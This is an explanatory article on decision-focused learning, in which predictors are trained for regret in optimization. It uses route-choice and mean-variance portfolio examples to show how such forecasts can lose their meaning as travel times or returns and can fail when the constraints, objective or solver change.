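# Decision-focused predictors: how their outputs lose predictive meaning and fail when reused

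## Training a forecast on the decision it leads to

A decision-focused predictor is a machine-learning model that supplies the unknown numbers in an optimization problem. Developers train it to improve the resulting decisions, giving the accuracy of the numbers less weight or none. Researchers in operations research and machine learning have applied this approach to vehicle routes, investment portfolios, inventories and health care. It can lead to better decisions than a conventional forecast, but the numbers may not be realistic predictions. For example, its "travel times" may not resemble real ones, and they can produce bad routes once somebody closes a road, adds a toll or installs different routing software.

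### From traffic data to a route

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) starts with a routing system that has to choose roads several times a day. The system has some information in advance, called features, such as the current traffic, the weather and whether the day is a holiday. A predictor uses the features to estimate a travel time for every stretch of road, and a solver (the procedure that turns predicted numbers into a decision) then finds the quickest route according to those estimates. Operations researchers call this chain predict-then-optimize. The actual drive may take more or less time than predicted.

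Suppose a driver can take the motorway, the river road or the hill road. This morning they will really take 30, 20 and 40 minutes. Write these true costs as a list, c = (30, 20, 40). A decision w is a list of the same length with a 1 for the chosen road and a 0 for the others, and the product c·w, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, is the time the trip takes. The feasible region S is the set of decisions the constraints allow, here one road out of three. The predictor does not have c. It outputs an estimate ĉ, and the solver returns w*(ĉ), the decision in S with the lowest predicted cost. With the true costs in hand the solver would have returned w*(c). The regret of the prediction is

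regret = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

The first term is the true cost of the decision that the prediction led to, and the second is the true cost of the best decision available. The predicted costs affect only which road is chosen.

Forecasts A and B are both invented. Forecast A is (24, 26, 40), which is 6 minutes out on two roads. A driver who follows it takes the motorway, for a regret of 30 − 20 = 10 minutes. Forecast B is (90, 5, 40), which is 60 minutes out on the motorway and 15 on the river road, but a driver who follows it takes the river road and has zero regret. Squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, is 72 for A and 3,825 for B.

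Accuracy still limits regret. According to the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), regret is never larger than the size of the prediction error multiplied by the greatest distance between two feasible decisions. For forecast A, this bound is 12 minutes and the actual regret is 10. A perfect prediction therefore always has zero regret. An inaccurate prediction can also have zero regret, as forecast B does, because every ĉ that leads to the same road has the same regret.

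Under this definition, a predictor that outputs zero for every road makes all the routes tie, and it would get a perfect score if the solver broke ties in the driver's favour. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by assuming that the solver picks the worst of the tied decisions.

### Two-stage and decision-focused training

In two-stage training, the developer collects past features and the travel times that followed, then fits the predictor to minimize the average squared error. The solver is used only after the predictor is finished. In their survey of the field, *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) call this prediction-focused learning and state its underlying assumption that better predictions will lead to better decisions. A 6-minute error adds the same amount to the training error whether it falls on a road nobody would take or on one of two roads nearly tied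 for the best choice.

Decision-focused learning puts the solver inside the training loop. For each past trip, the predictor outputs travel times and the solver uses them to pick a route. The developer then uses the recorded times to calculate the regret, which is how much longer that route takes than the best one, and adjusts the predictor to reduce it. A small change to a predicted time usually leaves the route unchanged, so regret is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the route switches. The flat stretches give gradient-based training no direction to move in. Most methods therefore train on a smoother substitute, such as Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO+ loss, which is convex and never falls below the regret.

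If the predictor could learn the true average cost for every set of features, there would be no need to accept less accurate outputs. When the objective is linear in the costs, as it is for travel time, Liu shows that those averages are all the solver needs to make the best decision on the information available. Real predictors fall short of this. They may be too simple for the pattern in the data, or the features may carry too little information. *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, 2018) argues that every model makes errors and that training determines where they fall, which two-stage training does without reference to the decision.

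Liu's tutorial illustrates the tradeoff between accurate predictions and good decisions with a choice between two routes. One route always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on a single feature x, which might stand for the weather, and the data run from x = 0 to x = 8. The right choice switches at about x = 1. A least-squares fit follows the data closely over the whole range but puts the switch at x = 4, so it picks the wrong route between 1 and 4. A second fit is much worse by the usual measure but puts the switch in the right place. Predicting the cost accurately at x = 7 doesn't help the driver, since the choice there is already clear.

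Wilder and colleagues found the same tradeoff in a larger problem. An advertiser chooses a few of 100 channels to reach as many of 500 customers as possible, and the predictor estimates the probability that each channel reaches each customer. The researchers built the instances from Yahoo bidding logs and generated the probabilities and features artificially. With ten channels to choose, the choices based on a one-layer neural network trained on decisions reached about 73 customers on average, compared with about 46 when the same network was trained for accuracy. The decision-trained network's squared error was roughly 17 times that of the accuracy-trained one.

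The paper calls the decision-trained outputs "seemingly nonsensical", but also identifies what they get right. Adding up a channel's probabilities gives the number of customers it would reach by itself. The network's totals closely tracked the true totals across channels (r² = 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation), which is what matters for picking the best channels. But every predicted total was at least 13, while most of the true ones were below 1. An advertiser who read the totals as numbers of customers would have overestimated the reach of most channels by a factor of more than ten.

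However, in the same experiment, a random forest, a more flexible model that averages many decision trees, had the lowest squared error of all when trained for accuracy alone, and its decisions were about as good as those of the decision-trained network. The features in this artificial task nearly determined the answer, so a capable model made few errors and it mattered little where they fell. In two further tasks built on real data, with weaker features, the forest fell well behind. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, note that accuracy and decision quality "are not inherently at odds". Liu adds that when the model class contains the true pattern, decision-focused training can need more data than ordinary fitting, because the step from predictions to decisions discards information. The case for decision-focused training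 is therefore strongest when the predictor is bound to make errors.

### Reading the number and using it again

A user might want a predicted travel time to be meaningful and reusable. It is meaningful if it can be read as minutes, so that a driver told "20" can plan to arrive in about 20 minutes. It is reusable if it still leads to a good decision after something in the problem has changed. These properties are distinct, though they often occur together and are easy to confuse.

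The standard test of meaning is calibration, the agreement between predicted values and the average of the observed outcomes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines it for yes-or-no events. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Formally, E[y | p(x) = v] = v, where p(x) is the forecast probability, v is any value it takes, y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and E is the average. For travel times, calibration means that the observed times average out to the prediction over all the trips with the same predicted times. Forecast B outputs 5 minutes for a road that takes 20, so if its numbers here are typical, it is badly calibrated.

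Calibration also supports some kinds of reuse, which Gopalan and Hu illustrate with the decision to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. The best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%, and someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that rule directly to the forecast. A neighbour deciding whether to hold a party outdoors has different losses, and so a different threshold, but can use the same forecast. The same argument applies to choosing a route if the predictor is calibrated for the whole list of road travel times at once. Over trips with the same predicted list, any route's average true travel time then equals its predicted time, so the route predicted to be quickest is quickest on average, whichever roads are open. Calibration for the whole list is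 a much stronger condition than getting each road's travel time right on average separately.

Still, a meaningful number can be useless. A predictor that always outputs each road's long-run average is perfectly calibrated, but it sends the driver down the same road every day. If a predictor instead multiplied every travel time by ten, its outputs would no longer mean minutes, but they would still identify the right road after any closure. They would fail when combined with a quantity on the ordinary scale. Suppose the river road acquires a $6 toll, which a driver who values an hour at $30 counts as 12 minutes. With the toll included, the river road is equivalent to 32 minutes and the motorway to 30. The inflated forecasts give 212 and 300, so the driver would still choose the river road. Whether outputs can be reused therefore depends on what has changed.

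### Constraints, objective, solver

If the river road closes, the constraints change, and so does the feasible region S. Forecast B predicts 90 minutes on the motorway and 40 on the hill road, so it now leads to the hill road, at a regret of 10 minutes. Forecast A, which led to the wrong choice before, now leads to the right one. These numbers are invented, but Lee and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of failure. They analyse problems where the objective has some curvature and the same constraints stay binding (that is, they hold with no slack). In these problems, the gradient of the regret is the prediction error ĉ − c, rescaled by the curvature, with every component removed along which the constraints allow no change of decision. Training on regret therefore does not correct errors in the removed components. The binding constraints determine which components are removed, so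 errors that did not affect the decision under the old constraints can affect it under new ones.

Changing the objective, as the toll did, alters which decisions are good but not which are permitted. Forecast B fails here too, because it puts the river road at 17 after the toll and that road is still chosen. Most research has not tested this case. Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) observe in *Online Decision-Focused Learning* that existing studies use a fixed batch of data and an objective that does not change over time.

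The decision also depends on the solver, which is easier to overlook. Two solvers given the same predictions can return different routes because they break ties differently or because one of them only approximates the best answer. Elmachtoub and Grigas first define regret relative to a particular solver, and remark that this dependence should seldom matter in practice because there is usually a single best decision. But some methods use different solvers in training and deployment. For linear problems, Wilder and colleagues train with a penalty on the squared size of the decision, which makes the solution vary smoothly with the predictions, and remove the penalty in deployment. They prove a limit on how much the penalty can worsen the decision for a given set of predictions. That limit does not show how well predictions trained with one solver work with another.

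### Decisions that come in sequence

A driver who can choose again at every junction faces a chain of decisions, as does a doctor who sees the same patient every week. The usual mathematical model of such a chain is a Markov decision process. The state is the situation at the moment of choosing, such as the junction, the hour and the traffic ahead. An action is one of the options available in that state, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Each action is followed by a reward, a number that scores that step; for the driver it could be minus the minutes spent. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

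In a sequential decision problem, the predictor outputs a model of the process, which may include the probability of each next state and the reward for each step. The solver, here called the planner, computes a policy from that model. The definition of regret carries over directly, as the gap in true total reward between the best policy and the one the planner found.

*DT²* (2026), a paper on digital twins (simulated stand-ins for a real system), cites several extensions of decision-focused learning to this setting from 2020 to 2024. It describes them as largely aiming for a model whose own best policy does well in reality. *DT²* instead aims for a model that ranks a given set of candidate policies in the right order. A model can lead the planner to one good policy and still score all the others wrongly. This matters when a hospital withdraws a treatment, gives side effects more weight in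 the reward, or replaces its planner with one that looks further ahead, because the planner may then choose a policy that the model was not trained to score correctly.

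## Route costs that pick the right road with the wrong travel times

Suppose two roads lead to the same town, and today they take 30 and 40 minutes. Three predictors output (3, 4), (300, 400) and (−7, 3) for these times. The third predicts a negative travel time for the first road. All three still have zero regret, because each leads the driver to choose the first road, which is faster.

If the traveller can also take a train that is known to take 20 minutes, the solver compares this 20 with the predicted road times. Given (3, 4) or (−7, 3), it still picks the first road, and the traveller loses 10 minutes. Given (300, 400), it picks the train, which is right, but only by luck. If the train took 35 minutes, the solver would still pick it over the first road, which takes 30, and the traveller would lose 5.

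Adding the train as an option when fitting the predictor would only partly help. If the train always takes 20 minutes, any predictions above 20 for both roads give zero regret, so (21, 22) is as good as (30, 40). Trips with many different known train times would force the first road's prediction to 30 minutes, but the second road's prediction would still only have to be higher than the first's.

### Changes that preserve every comparison

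The simplest way to change the predictions without changing the ranking of routes is to multiply them all by a positive number α. Since (αĉ)·w = α(ĉ·w), every route's predicted cost changes by the same factor. Wan and Liu (2026) prove this for any problem with a linear objective in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, and conclude that the predictor should learn the direction of the cost vector, not its length.

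The factor can also differ from trip to trip, because regret is calculated for each trip separately. A predictor could output ten times the true minutes on rainy mornings and a tenth of them on dry ones without affecting regret, so no single conversion factor would turn its outputs back into minutes.

Adding the same constant to every street's travel time doesn't change which route is fastest if all the permitted routes have the same number of streets. The usual test problem in this field is a grid of 5 × 5 junctions, where the driver travels from the north-west corner to the south-east corner, moving only south or east. The grid has 40 streets and 70 possible routes, each 8 streets long, so adding 5 minutes to each street adds 40 minutes to every route.

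Adding the same time to every street can change the chosen route when the routes have different numbers of streets. Suppose a direct road takes 30 minutes and a detour over two streets takes 12 + 12 = 24. Adding 10 minutes to every street gives 40 for the direct road and 44 for the detour, so the solver switches to the direct road, with a regret of 6 minutes.

A third kind of change works on any road network. Give each junction i an arbitrary number pᵢ, called its potential, and replace the cost cᵢⱼ of the street from i to j with cᵢⱼ + pⱼ − pᵢ. If one junction has a potential of 10 and the rest have 0, every street into that junction looks 10 minutes longer and every street out of it looks 10 minutes shorter. A route through the junction gains 10 and loses 10. In general, the potentials of all the intermediate junctions cancel, and a route from s to t changes by pₜ − pₛ, whichever way it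 goes. (The same cancellation occurs in sequential problems, where it is known as reward shaping.)

On the grid, adding a constant to every street is a special case of this, with potentials that rise by the same amount at each step south or east. Raising all 25 potentials together changes nothing, so they give 24 independent ways to alter the 40 predicted costs. That leaves 16 quantities that can affect the route, one for each city block. Each is the difference in time between going east then south around the block and going south then east. The difference in time between any two routes is a sum of these block differences, with signs that depend on which route passes on which side. So a predictor can have zero regret on every trip while getting only 16 combinations of its 40 outputs right, and those only up to a common factor.

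Potentials remain harmless when the driver changes origin or destination on the same one-way streets, because every route between the new endpoints still changes by the same amount. They cause errors when the driver chooses between destinations. If one hospital has a potential of 15 and another has 0, the first looks 15 minutes further away than it is. Potentials also cause errors when the same outputs are used for traffic in the opposite direction, a kind of change Lee and colleagues tested on the grid. The predicted time for a street that runs south into the junction with potential 10 is 10 minutes too long. A driver who now goes north on that street leaves the junction, so the time would have to be 10 minutes too short for the errors to cancel. It is still 10 minutes too long, so a route that enters from the west and leaves to the north looks 20 minutes too long.

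### All the costs that share a best route

A prediction has zero regret if it ranks the truly best route first, even if it ranks the others wrongly, as Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decision-Focused Learning: Through the Lens of Learning to Rank*. With two roads, putting the best one first makes the whole ranking right, and scaling and shifting (30, 40) can produce every prediction that does so. With three roads, a prediction can put the best road first and still get the order of the other two wrong.

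In the earlier example, the true times for the motorway, the river road and the hill road were (30, 20, 40) minutes, and forecast B was (90, 5, 40). The river road is actually 10 minutes faster than the motorway and 20 minutes faster than the hill road, but forecast B makes it 85 and 35 minutes faster. No scale factor or shift turns the true gaps into the predicted ones. Forecast B also ranks the two slower roads in the wrong order, which is why it failed when the river road closed.

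The set of predictions for which a decision w remains optimal is

{ĉ : ĉ·w ≤ ĉ·v for every v in S}.

This set is a cone, which means that it contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Tang and Khalil (2023), in *CaVE*, build it from the constraints that are binding at w, by adding up their coefficients with non-negative weights. (When the solver minimizes cost and the constraints are upper limits, these sums give −ĉ.)

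In the construction for routes, the rule that a driver who enters a junction must also leave it is an equality, and it contributes the potentials, which can be positive or negative. The limits on how often each street can be used, at least zero times and at most once, contribute changes in one direction only. The best route therefore stays the same however far predicted times rise on streets off it or fall on streets along it. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues describe the same effect for a knapsack problem, where the task is to pack the most valuable items within a capacity. Overestimating the value of items that belong in the knapsack increases the prediction error but doesn't change the selection.

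The training data can therefore leave the predicted costs almost undetermined. Elmachtoub and Grigas give an example with two roads, 20 observations and a single feature that runs from 0 to 2. They fit one straight line to each road's cost. Any two lines have zero regret on all 20 observations if they cross at a feature value between 0.8 and 0.9 and predict the lower cost for the right road on each side. Their slopes and heights can otherwise vary freely. Since all these pairs have the same regret, the pair a developer gets depends on the surrogate loss and the starting values.

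Tang and Khalil use the cone directly as a training target. Their loss is the negative cosine of the angle between the prediction and a nearby point in the cone of the true best solution, so it reaches its minimum of −1 anywhere inside the cone and does not depend on the length of the prediction. They chose this design for speed, since finding a point in the cone is much easier than solving a vehicle-routing problem at every training step. They report regret comparable to that of slower methods.

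### The regret gradient as filtered prediction error

The result of Lee and colleagues mentioned earlier makes the link between these geometric facts and training exact. In their setting the solver minimizes φ(z) + ĉ·z, where z is the decision and φ is a known part of the objective. Write e = ĉ − c for the prediction error. Up to a constant factor, e is also the gradient of the squared error. Their theorem is that the gradient of regret with respect to the prediction equals Pe, with

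P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of φ, and J has one row for each binding constraint. Multiplying by P rescales the error by the curvature of φ and removes every component that is a combination of the rows of J. This method is called PEAR, for Projected Error As Regret-gradient.

The theorem assumes that the function φ curves upwards in every direction, that no binding constraint is a combination of the others, and that each binding inequality has a strictly positive multiplier, which keeps it binding when the predictions change slightly.

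A small invented case shows the formula at work. A fleet operator sends a share z₁ of its vehicles down the first road and z₂ down the second. Crowding adds 10(z₁² + z₂²) minutes to the average trip, so the curvature is 20. With true times of 30 and 40, the best split is 75% and 25%. Consider three predictions:

- For (−7, 3), the error is −37 on both roads. The constraint z₁ + z₂ = 1 removes all of it, and the gradient is zero. The operator already has the best split.
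- For (3, 4), the errors are −27 and −36. Removing their average leaves 4.5 and −4.5, and dividing by 20 gives a gradient of (0.225, −0.225). A training step lowers the first prediction and raises the second, which widens the gap towards the true 10 minutes.
- For (300, 400), the operator sends every vehicle down the first road. The limit z₂ ≥ 0 now binds as well, the two constraints fix both shares, and the gradient is zero. Yet the average trip takes 1.25 minutes longer than it would with the best split.

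The curvature has restored some sense of scale here, because crowding is measured in real minutes and the solver adds it to the predictions. The shift by 37 minutes is still invisible to training. On the 5 × 5 grid, the components removed by the junction rules are exactly the potentials. (One of the 25 rules follows from the others and has to be dropped to satisfy the second assumption.)

An ordinary shortest-path problem has no curvature, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Lee and colleagues therefore add a small quadratic term. Because the gradient can still be weak, they also put back some of the removed error, scaled to a tenth of the length of the regret gradient. The version of PEAR tested on linear problems thus does not train on regret alone, and the restored error pushes the outputs towards accuracy. On a knapsack benchmark with 100 items and the most nonlinear data, PEAR's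 regret was 0.44% of the best attainable value, compared with 0.76% for SPO+ and 2.29% for training on squared error.

### The zero prediction

The zero prediction, ĉ = 0, makes all the routes tie, so it belongs to the cone of every decision. The same is true of a predictor that outputs 1 for every street of the grid, which gives all 70 routes a total of 8, and of any set of potentials with no travel times added.

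Elmachtoub and Grigas's worst-case rule for ties leads to what they call the unambiguous SPO loss:

loss(ĉ, c) = max c·w − c·w*(c), where the maximum runs over all decisions w that are optimal for ĉ.

For the two roads, (0, 0) now has a loss of 40 − 30 = 10, the same as choosing the slower road outright.

This makes training a pessimistic bilevel problem. In a bilevel problem, a leader (here the developer who fits the predictor) moves first, and a follower (the solver) responds with an optimal decision. The optimistic version assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The pessimistic version, which is harder to solve, assumes that ties go against the leader. According to *Pessimistic bilevel optimization approach for decision-focused learning* (2025), earlier work only approximated the pessimistic version, for example with SPO+. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic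 Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) takes the worst case over a wider set of decisions, whose size depends on a tolerance τ.

If τ is a margin in predicted cost, it also rules out predictions that are close to a tie. With τ = 2, both roads would count as possible choices under the prediction (3, 4), which would have a loss of 10. Without a tolerance, worst-case tie-breaking rules out only exact ties, so the prediction (0.003, 0.004) still has zero loss.

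The zero prediction is also a problem for contrastive losses, which compare the true best solution with a stored set of other feasible solutions. Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Losses and Solution Caching for Predict-and-Optimize*, start with a loss that sums ĉ·(v* − v) over the stored solutions v, where v* is the true best solution. They say that a predictor can minimize this loss by outputting zero costs, and they subtract the true costs c from ĉ to prevent this.

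However, for a fixed set of stored solutions, that replacement only adds a constant, so it can't change which predictions are best. For the two roads, the original loss is the first prediction minus the second. This is 0 for (0, 0), −1 for (3, 4) and −100 for (300, 400), so inflated predictions get a lower loss than predictions of zero.

The argument about zero does apply to a variant that compares v* only with the stored solution that has the lowest predicted cost, because there the replacement adds that solution's regret to the loss. The reported results fit this. On three knapsack problems, the replacement lowered the variant's average regret from 1,277 to 764, 912 to 562, and 491 to 327. With the loss that uses all the stored solutions, regret went from 912 to 1,024, 760 to 770, and 2,475 to 2,474. Even with the replacement, the variant doesn't determine the scale of the predictions,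 because (3, 4) already picks the right road and has zero loss.

### How much scale the surrogate losses restore

SPO+ does respond to scale. Its definition can be rearranged as

SPO+ = max (c − 2ĉ)·(w − w*(c)), where the maximum runs over all feasible decisions w.

This loss takes each alternative's true extra cost over the best decision and subtracts twice its predicted extra cost. The loss is zero when every alternative's predicted extra cost is at least half its true extra cost. For the two roads, it equals 10 minus twice the predicted gap, or zero if that is negative.

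Elmachtoub and Grigas show that the exact regret can be written with a multiplier α in front of the prediction ĉ, chosen each time to minimize the expression. Any rescaling of ĉ is therefore offset by a change in α. SPO+ fixes α at 2, which is the 2 in the formula, so the size of the prediction affects the loss.

Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues propose other losses with a similar effect. Their margin loss is zero only if the best solution is predicted to be better than the others by at least a set margin. Their pairwise-difference loss is the squared error in the predicted gap between two solutions. The table applies these losses to the two roads, with a margin of 5 minutes and worst-case tie-breaking.

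| Prediction | Regret, two roads | Regret with a 20-minute train | SPO+ | Margin loss | Squared error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 40) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 81 |
| (300, 400) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,100 |
| (−7, 3) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

On a single trip, SPO+ and the margin loss bound the predicted gap only from below, while the pairwise-difference loss bounds it on both sides. None of them penalizes the shift in (−7, 3), because all three depend only on the difference between the roads' predicted times. When the train is added, that prediction still leads to a choice 10 minutes slower than the best one.

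SPO+ can limit how large a predicted gap gets when the same features are followed by different outcomes. Suppose that on mornings that look alike in the data, the second road is equally likely to take 10 minutes longer than the first, 30 minutes longer or 10 minutes less. The average gap, measured as the second road's time minus the first's, is 10 minutes. A predicted gap of 100 has an average SPO+ loss of 70, because SPO+ penalizes it heavily on the mornings when the second road is quicker. A predicted gap of 1 has an average loss of 16, and any predicted gap from 5 to 15 reaches the minimum of about 13.3.

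Elmachtoub and Grigas prove more generally that the true mean minimizes the expected SPO+ loss if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean, with positive density at every cost vector, and the mean has a single best decision. They also state that it is the only minimizer. For routes, the minimizer can be unique only up to shifts and potentials, because SPO+ depends on cost differences between feasible decisions, which those changes don't affect.

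The symmetry condition is hard for travel times to meet, because a traffic jam can add an hour to a half-hour trip, but no trip can be shortened by more than its usual length. Without symmetry, the result can fail badly. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the mean cost vector is (2, 2), but the only minimizer of the expected SPO+ loss is (0, 0), the degenerate prediction that the worst-case rule was meant to exclude.

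Another loss from Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues compares the predicted total cost of each stored solution with its true total. This fixes the scale and penalizes the shift in (−7, 3). But it does not penalize potentials on a longer route when the origin and destination have the same potential, because the totals do not change. A predictor trained this way could give the right time for every complete trip while being wrong about most streets along the way.

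Wan and Liu's surrogate divides each true cost vector by its length, so the training targets have a fixed scale but are not in minutes. It trains the predictor on these targets with squared error and gives more weight to trips with longer cost vectors. If two roads take 30 and 40 minutes, the vector (30, 40) has length 50, so the target is (0.6, 0.8). The target stays the same if both roads take twice as long in the rush hour. A solver that compares 0.6 with the train's 20 minutes picks the road, even though the train is faster.

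## Stock-return forecasts shaped by the portfolio they feed

An investor has to divide money among assets without knowing what they will return. In mean-variance optimization, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, the investor chooses a list of weights w, the share of the money in each asset, to maximize

w·μ − λ w·Σw.

Here μ lists the expected returns. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each return varies and how the returns move together, so w·Σw is the variance of the portfolio's return. The risk aversion λ sets how much expected return the investor will give up to reduce that variance. The weights must add up to 1 (the budget constraint) and usually cannot be negative, which rules out short selling (selling borrowed shares to bet that their price will fall).

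The predictor supplies the expected returns μ, and the solver weighs them against a risk term that the predictor doesn't control. In practice, this only partly ties the forecasts to a real scale, although the effect of crowding on the fleet operator's forecasts suggests that it should do more.

Two hypothetical funds, A and B, have uncorrelated returns, each with a volatility of 20% a year (a variance of 0.04), and expected returns of 8% and 4%. The best share of A is ½ + (μ_A − μ_B)/(0.16λ), or 75% at λ = 1. Adding 50 percentage points to both forecasts doesn't change the gap between them, so the portfolio stays the same. Multiplying the original forecasts by ten widens the gap to 40 percentage points, and the formula gives a share of 300%. Since the investor cannot sell B short, everything goes into A, and the regret is half a percentage point of risk-adjusted return a year.

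### From squared error to regret in five steps

Lee, Tae and Lee (2024), in *Anatomy of Machines for Markowitz*, studied how return forecasts change as training moves from accuracy towards regret. (They are a different group from the Lee, Jin and Lee of the gradient theorem.) Their training loss is

α · regret + (1 − α) · squared error,

with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At α = 0 this is two-stage training, and at α = 1 only regret counts. The researchers multiplied the squared error by 10 to bring the two parts to a similar size. They took the covariance matrix from past returns, so the network had to predict only μ.

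The first version of the study used daily returns of ten US industry portfolios from 2019 to the start of 2024. A small network predicted each day's returns from the previous 30 days. The table shows results on the 100 test days, averaged over five random seeds.

| λ | Regret, α = 0 | Regret, α = 0.75 | Regret, α = 1 | Squared error, α = 0 | Squared error, α = 0.75 | Squared error, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
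| 1 | 0.0167 | 0.0156 | 0.0083 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.9889 |
| 3 | 0.0154 | 0.0109 | 0.0082 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 | 0.5098 |
| 5 | 0.0128 | 0.0090 | 0.0057 | 0.0015 | 0.0009 | 0.0877 |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 0.0046 | 0.0033 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 | 0.0155 |

At λ = 1, training on regret alone halved the regret but multiplied the squared error by about 660, making the typical error about 26 times larger. The correlation between predicted and actual returns still tended to rise with α. Correlation doesn't change when every forecast is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number, so it could rise even when the sizes of the forecasts were badly wrong.

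The squared error was lower at α = 0.75 than at α = 0, and became very large only when the loss had no accuracy term. Lee, Tae and Lee guess that including some regret in the loss makes the predictions more robust. But keeping the accuracy term limited the reduction in regret when risk aversion was low. At λ = 1, the predictor with α = 0.75 achieved only 13% of the reduction that came from dropping the term, compared with 77% at λ = 10.

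A later version, *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2025), switched to individual stocks, using the 30 in the Dow Jones Industrial Average and those in the S&P 100 from 2010 to 2024. It used a four-layer network and again compared five values of α. Portfolios had to hold at least k stocks, and those built from the regret-trained forecasts held exactly k at every level of risk aversion.

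At α = 1, the forecasts behind these portfolios were too high by about 0.5 to 1.5 for the stocks the portfolios held most, and too low by about the same amount for the stocks they held least. The paper doesn't state a unit, so the size of this bias is hard to compare with an ordinary stock return. The errors would be 50 to 150 percentage points if the figures are decimal fractions, or 0.5 to 1.5 points if they are percentages.

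Both versions also report the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility. The ratio mostly rose with α in the first version, but often peaked at an intermediate α in the later one.

### Errors tilted by the inverse covariance

Lee, Tae and Lee attribute the change in the forecasts to the gradient used in training. The gradient of squared error treats each asset separately, while the gradient of regret combines the errors of different assets through the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹.

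The effect is easiest to see without any constraints. The solver's best portfolio is then Σ⁻¹μ̂/(2λ), where μ̂ is the forecast. Putting this into the objective, with e = μ̂ − μ for the forecast error, gives

regret = e·Σ⁻¹e / (4λ), with gradient Σ⁻¹e / (2λ).

Suppose two stocks each have a variance of 0.04, and their correlation is 0.9. Overestimating one stock's return by a point and underestimating the other's by a point causes 19 times as much regret as overestimating both by a point. The stocks are near substitutes, so a small predicted difference between them leads the investor to buy a lot of one and sell a lot of the other. Training on regret therefore penalizes errors in the predicted difference most heavily.

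This explains the order in which training corrects errors, but not a bias that remains at the end. Since Σ⁻¹ is invertible, the gradient is zero only when the forecast is exact (e = 0). Actual returns are noisy, so a predictor can at best forecast their average given the features, and that average minimizes both the expected value of this regret and expected squared error. If Σ is fixed and the predictor has a free constant for each asset, training to the minimum brings every asset's average error on the training data to zero.

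Butler and Kwon (2021), in *Integrating prediction in mean-variance portfolio optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for linear regression. They derive an exact solution to the regret-training problem when there are no constraints or only equality constraints such as the budget, and show that the resulting coefficients are unbiased if the covariance estimate is right. A wrong estimate creates bias. If the solver doubles every variance and covariance, the forecasts must also double to produce the right portfolio. But Lee, Tae and Lee calculate regret with the same covariance matrix that their solver uses, so this bias can't explain their result.

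The derivation in the paper's first version maximizes the Sharpe ratio instead, again without constraints. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number doesn't change that ratio, so its gradient is also zero at any positive multiple of the true returns, which would permit inflated forecasts. But the experiments use the mean-variance objective, in which the risk term fixes the scale of the forecasts unless a constraint binds.

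The first version also reports the correlation between an asset's entries in the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ and its predicted return. At α = 1, this correlation was 0.72 for λ = 1 and 0.24 for λ = 10. At α = 0, it was about 0.05. Training on regret evidently puts information about risk into the return forecasts. The direction of the relationship is less certain, because the paper's conclusion describes the opposite, with lower predictions for assets whose entries are large.

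### The budget and the ban on short selling

The constraints allow the bias that the gradient would remove in an unconstrained problem. The budget constraint alone allows only a constant added to every forecast, as in the fleet example. A constant shift does not explain why forecasts are too high for the most-held stocks and too low for the least-held.

The ban on short selling can explain half of that pattern. A stock with zero weight stays out of the portfolio however far its forecast falls. *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization* (Wang and Hasuike, 2026) states the conditions for an optimal portfolio using an adjusted score for each asset, which is its predicted return minus trading costs and a penalty for the risk it adds. All the assets in the portfolio have the same score, and no excluded asset has a higher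 one. The forecasts for excluded assets therefore have an upper limit but no lower one.

Equal scores would still determine the differences between the forecasts for the assets in the portfolio, unless the portfolio is at a corner. There, the constraints determine every weight and the gradient is zero, as for the fleet operator. In the two-fund example with λ = 1, any predicted gap of 8 points or more puts everything into A, so gaps of 40 and 400 points have the same regret. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes the same effect in linear problems with a small quadratic smoothing term: once one option's prediction leads the rest by more than the size of that term, the solver selects only that option.

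A portfolio of exactly k stocks may be such a corner. If the minimum of k comes from a cap of 1/k on each weight, every stock in the portfolio must be at its cap. Raising the forecasts for those stocks and lowering the forecasts for the others then does not change the decision, and the reported biases are in these directions.

A plausible reason for the bias is that training widens the gap between forecasts whenever the portfolio holds too little of a stock that did well, but has no gradient to narrow it again once the portfolio is at a corner. Training would then repeatedly raise the forecast for a stock that did well over much of the training period. The squared errors in the table fit this explanation, since they fall from 0.99 to 0.016 as λ rises from 1 to 10. A higher λ means a more risk-averse investor, who spreads money over more assets and so leaves fewer weights at their limits.

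This is still an inference. The 2025 version states that its theory covers only the unconstrained problem. One could test the inference directly by training the same network with and without short selling and comparing the biases.

### The same forecasts at another risk aversion

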